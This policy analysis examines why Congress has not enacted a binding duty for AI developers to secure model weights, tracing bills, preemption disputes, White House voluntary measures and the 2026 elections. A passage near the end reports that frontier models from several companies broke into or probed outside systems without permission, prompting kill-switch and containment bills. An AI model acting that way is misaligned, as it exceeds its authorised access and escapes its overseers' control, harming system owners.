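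Pretraining loss might provide an earlier warning. It measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be at that point. But it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes next, when models learn to solve science problems, among other things, so a limit based on loss could miss skills that matter for weapons. Kaplan was discussing how laboratories might pace their own progress, not a security law, and he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit even for that.

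Protecting a harmless model wastes money, but failing to protect a dangerous one is worse, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. This is a good reason to set a low compute threshold for basic protection and to require that protection before training starts. Capability tests could then show which models need the more expensive measures.

A low threshold would still miss small specialist models, so an official would also need the power to add a model by name. The European Union can already directly designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, and its compute thresholds are lower than those in most American bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS. Congress would have to limit such a power carefully, given how abruptly the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026. It could require the official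 to publish the reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and to let the company contest them. Larkfield would then have to protect its internal model and its chatbot from the start of training, and the biology model once an official had shown why it was dangerous.

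## Why has no binding security duty passed?

Neither chamber of Congress appears to have voted on a bill that would require private developers to protect their model weights, so no member has had to explain a vote against one. The Senate took no action on S. 5616 after its introduction, and the FRONTIER Act does not appear to have had a committee vote. Evidence of the reasons therefore has to come from what members said about other AI bills, the measures that did pass, and the timing. Some causes are on record, such as a senator's stated objection, but many are inferred.

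### Running out of time

S. 5616 failed partly for lack of time. Romney introduced it 15 days before that Congress ended, most of them over the holidays, and he was about to retire from the Senate.

Reed, Moran, King and Hassan all stayed in the Senate after Romney left, but none of them appears to have reintroduced the bill. Lack of time does not explain this, because the sponsors had published their framework eight months before the bill. The main AI proposals of 2025 would have produced advice or tests but no duty to secure model weights. Congress apparently had no bill with such a duty for more than 18 months, until Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026.

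Republican leaders cited the calendar again in 2026. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities, and said he did not see an AI solution getting a vote (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). But Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, S. 2938, 15 months before the Congress ended. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote almost a year later.

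Congress can also move quickly. It enacted section 6601 just over six months after H.R. 3919 was introduced. Lack of time probably matters most for bills that leaders have already chosen not to hurry.

### Committee chairs and party leaders

Romney and his colleagues addressed their 2024 framework to Schumer, who then controlled the Senate's schedule. The next month, Schumer released a roadmap under which committees would pass separate AI bills instead of one large package. That December, Axios (2024) reported that senators considered some subjects, such as AI in elections, particularly urgent, and that the Senate Commerce Committee had to reschedule its session on AI bills several times.

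Axios also reported that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who was about to become the committee's chairman, had objected to several AI measures that other lawmakers hoped to attach to must-pass bills. He and a few other Republicans kept them out. One such measure would have given a firm legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a testing group at NIST.

S. 5616 would have gone much further by creating an office in the Commerce Department that could prohibit a model's release. Cruz's committee oversees that department, so it would probably have handled any new version of the bill in 2025. Cruz would have been unlikely to welcome one, but this is an inference, since he does not appear to have commented publicly on S. 5616.

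*Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) argues more generally that Congress has so few specialists on its staff that it tends to write narrow, uncontroversial provisions that can be attached to a larger bill. Congress has just over half as many committee staff as it had at the peak in the early 1990s.

Section 6601 fits that description very well. But Lenhart is describing Congress in general. Some members did write long, detailed AI bills, such as the draft of the Great American AI Act, so getting members to agree on a text seems to have been harder than drafting one.

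### The White House's voluntary measures

President Trump can't be the reason S. 5616 failed, because it lapsed before he took office on January 20, 2025. The senators' framework had also made no progress during eight months under Biden, whose order on AI required developers to report on their largest models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. He can also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

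Trump's opposition has mattered more since then. In September 2026 he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He argued that the country could not halt AI development without losing its lead over China. The speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor, so Johnson could block a bill even if a committee approved it.

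The administration has offered substitutes for a law. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, a company can decline to have its models reviewed, and a review would not protect the models' weights.

In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Outsiders can't easily tell whether these measures include any protection for model weights.

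Trump went further on September 29, when he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. The outside review somewhat resembles the audits in the FRONTIER Act. An auditor might well examine how a company guards its weights, but the listed terms include no standard for guarding them, and the accord is voluntary, so it carries no fines.

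On October 16, CISA and centers at NIST and the NSA also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions limits on the agents' access to tools and networks, which might also make it harder to move weights out of a company. S. 5616 would have had the same three agencies work on mandatory standards for protecting weights.

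The administration has been willing to coerce AI companies in other ways. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and Trump signed a defense act that orders security requirements for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. In September he wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He may object mainly to permanent rules that would limit his own discretion as well as the companies', though he has not said so.

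Some members see the voluntary program as a reason to legislate. Hawley told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally, and that his bill would "put a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue.

### What the companies asked for

IBM, the software association SIIA and the ACLU lobbied against parts of earlier proposals, but they objected mostly to limits on releasing or exporting models, which a duty to guard unpublished weights would not impose.

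The AI developer Anthropic asked for a binding security duty in 2023 and again in 2026. Committee members approved the ENFORCE Act almost unanimously despite opposition. The bill went no further, but nothing on record shows that lobbying stopped it.

The clearest report of a company holding up a bill concerns Anthropic. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays an account from Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress. The three senators were reportedly close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The company wanted the law to require public disclosures about risks, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions (court orders to stop doing something). The account is secondhand, from unnamed sources, and the reported dispute was not about the security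 of model weights.

Anthropic also gave a few congressional offices its own draft bill in October, which Politico obtained. Under the bill, as Lau and colleagues describe it, outside evaluators would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

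Safety advocates called Anthropic's proposal weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic replied that it would revise the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

A developer that wants federal rules can still slow them down by disputing how the government would enforce them. Such disputes matter more when members of Congress want the industry's agreement first. Republican Senator Thom Tillis told Roll Call that companies should work out how to regulate themselves, and Congress could then "codify some" of the results.

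### Doubts about the weapons argument

In 2023 and 2024, several experts and advocacy groups doubted that AI added much to the threat from biological and other weapons, and the early trials gave them some support. These doubts may have made senators less interested in S. 5616, but no senator appears to have cited them as a reason to oppose it.

The explanation fits 2026 less well. Cruz, who had kept AI measures out of must-pass bills two years earlier, wrote that he was working with two colleagues on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, according to Stan. Johnson said concerns that AI could wipe out humanity were overstated, but a member can agree with him and still believe that a stolen model would help a terrorist group.

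Doubt that chatbots help people make weapons might help explain why Congress left the weapons definition out of section 6601 but kept the language on theft by hostile states. A member who wants to keep American technology from China can support NSA guidance without taking a view on whether chatbots help people make nerve agents. The negotiators gave no public reason for the change.

### The fight over state laws

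AI bills have also run into a dispute over whether federal law should override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In 2025 Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a large tax and spending package. States that regulated AI would have risked losing federal broadband money, though it was unclear whether the threat applied only to a new $500 million fund or to the full $42.5 billion program.

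Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the provision would hold the money "hostage". The Texas Tribune (2025) listed four Republican senators among the provision's strongest opponents: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Blackburn cosponsored a five-year compromise, then turned against it. She said that until Congress passed protections of its own, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2025).

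The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The majority must include senators who disagree about much of the rest of AI policy, so the vote is better evidence that the deal had collapsed than that all 99 wanted AI regulation.

Later that year the White House and House Republican leaders tried to put a moratorium into the defense bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, eventually conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for it.

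Neither provision would have protected any model weights, but the dispute affects bills that would. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that both attempts failed because they offered no meaningful federal standard in exchange for overriding state laws. Since then, legislators have tended to pair preemption with a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, and the draft that Cruz and his colleagues were discussing would also override state laws. A duty to secure weights therefore comes with preemption, which many of its likely supporters dislike.

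Roll Call reported that the FRONTIER Act's override of state law had made the bill unpopular with some AI safety advocates and Democrats. Cantwell opposes an override if the federal standard is too weak, so lawmakers must settle almost everything else in the bill before they can agree on the override.

The dispute over overriding state AI laws is one of the best-supported explanations for why no security duty has passed in 2026. It cannot explain the failure in 2024, because S. 5616 lapsed about six months before the Senate voted on the moratorium on state AI laws. A bill that required security for model weights and left state laws alone would avoid the dispute, but nobody appears to have introduced one since then. That may be because its sponsors would have less to offer Republicans who want the override.

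Online child safety has made the bargaining harder. Cruz canceled a committee session before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. According to the privacy association IAPP, the House's child safety package lacks Senate support largely because it has no "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Senate's AI draft uses the same legal idea, so it could meet similar resistance in the House.

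### Why did the NSA guidance get through?

In 2025, leaders tried to put four AI measures into bills that Congress was almost certain to pass.

| Measure | Larger bill | Who would have to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Tax and spending package | States | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, second attempt | Defense act for fiscal 2026 | States | Left out |
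| NSA guidance on AI theft (section 6601) | Defense act for fiscal 2026 | The NSA | Enacted |
| Security requirements for military AI suppliers (section 1513) | Defense act for fiscal 2026 | The Defense Department and its contractors | Enacted |

Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill was not enough to get it enacted, since the moratorium failed twice. The two measures that succeeded imposed no requirements on companies that did no business with the government. They gave the industry little to oppose, left state laws alone and did not conflict with Trump's preference for voluntary measures. The two intelligence committees also negotiated section 6601 between themselves, so it probably did not need Cruz's help.

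Comparing the guidance with a binding security duty supports the explanations based on opposition to regulation, preemption and committee jurisdiction. It counts against the explanation that Congress lacked time, because Congress found time for the guidance. But the guidance differed from a security duty in all three respects, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

In Section 1513, Congress ordered binding requirements for protecting model weights when the government was the customer, which is some evidence that members do not object to security standards as such. A better test would be to attach a duty on all large developers to a defense bill, without affecting state laws, but no leader appears to have tried this.

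### Was Congress waiting for an alarming event?

The scares of 2026 were not enough to make Congress pass a binding security duty. In September alone, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, and OpenAI's had reached US and Australian government websites. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

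Some industry leaders were alarmed too. Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Three days later, it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

These events pushed senators to act. LaCasse (2026), citing Semafor, wrote that the resignation largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill. The resignation can't have been the only motive, since the Commerce Committee had already planned a session before the August recess. Yet Republican senators blocked two attempts that month to pass AI safety bills quickly.

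Both sponsors used unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried it on September 16 with his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would have required companies selling advanced models in the United States to build in a "kill switch" to shut the models down, controlled by the companies and not the government. Kennedy thought his bill was the only idea that could pass soon. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably after them too.

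Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because he wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. He warned that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

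Paul's concern about scope was reasonable, because an unclear definition could subject ordinary software companies to a rule meant for a few developers. But that is a reason to amend the definition, and Congress has been studying AI risks since at least 2023.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored the other blocked bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). This was probably S. 5061, which would give the NSA access to frontier models before their release. That bill might cover almost any model, so Paul's complaint about breadth could also apply to it, but it is unclear whether the Republican who objected raised that complaint. The Senate passed two other Warner bills, one of them on cybersecurity in health care.

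These objections show how the bills stopped, but they are weak evidence of what most senators wanted, because a single senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent. Thune could have scheduled an ordinary vote on either bill, though it would have taken floor time and probably needed 60 votes to end debate. Kennedy and Paul are both Republicans, so the split did not follow party lines. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, also found lawmakers divided on AI within their own parties.

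Both bills responded to incidents in which AI agents got into other people's systems, not to thefts, so members proposed kill switches and containment rules. Neither bill would have required a company to protect its weights. The events of 2026 show that a serious scare does not always produce a law, but they don't show what Congress would do if thieves copied a frontier model and someone used it in an attack.

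### How the Senate talks stalled

The bill with the best prospects in the fall of 2026 came from Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Aides said it built on a bill by Thune and Klobuchar that had cleared committee in the previous Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week.

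A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the talks as facing "a rocky road ahead". The senators disagreed over how far the bill should go. Cantwell, who was not part of the negotiations, had made her concerns public and wanted strong federal standards and independent testing.

Under the terms reported by Reuters and summarized by Stan, developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

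The reported duty concerns product design, so it might not cover the security of the servers that hold the weights. But a court might find that a company that left a dangerous model easy to steal had failed to prevent a catastrophe. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and it is unclear whether their draft mentioned theft.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any committee session would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Trump signed his accord with the companies the same day. The accord can't have caused the standstill, which Cruz and Klobuchar had already confirmed that morning, but it may have made a law seem less urgent.

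The senators do not appear to have reached an agreement or introduced a bill by early December.

### What the November elections change

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026). The question combined AI with data centers, which many voters oppose in their own communities, so the result is weak evidence about support for securing model weights.

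The change removes some of the obstacles. Johnson will no longer decide what reaches the House floor, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to replace him as speaker, has cited Trahan's bill as an example of his party's work on AI. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee. If Cantwell, its senior Democrat, takes over, she will probably demand a stronger federal standard before she accepts any override of state laws.

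Trump could still veto a bill that passed both chambers. If every Democrat supported the bill, ending debate in the Senate would take four Republican votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House, assuming everyone voted. A security duty therefore needs either Trump's consent or far more Republicans to break with him than have done so on any AI bill so far. Sponsors could add the duty to a defense bill that he wants to sign, but the other negotiators would have to agree to keep it there.

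Disputes over jurisdiction will continue under the Democrats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI, but that some of the party's incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Senate Democrats kept Schumer as their leader on December 1. He has not taken a position on a joint House-Senate committee on AI, which his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, had supported.

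More states may also pass laws, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments. New state laws would give companies a stronger reason to want a federal override, and perhaps to accept stricter federal rules in return. Democrats would also have more to lose from an override with weak federal rules.

In the remaining weeks of the current Congress, the fiscal 2027 defense bill is still the most likely way to enact any AI measure. But a scandal over Nvidia's ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset has turned attention to chips, and members of both parties are pushing to add stricter chip export controls to the bill.

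In January, the new committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which do not need Trump's signature. Senator Ed Markey suggested on election night that Democrats would issue many of them. If the committees ask for companies' internal security assessments, Congress could learn for the first time how well the leading developers protect their model weights.
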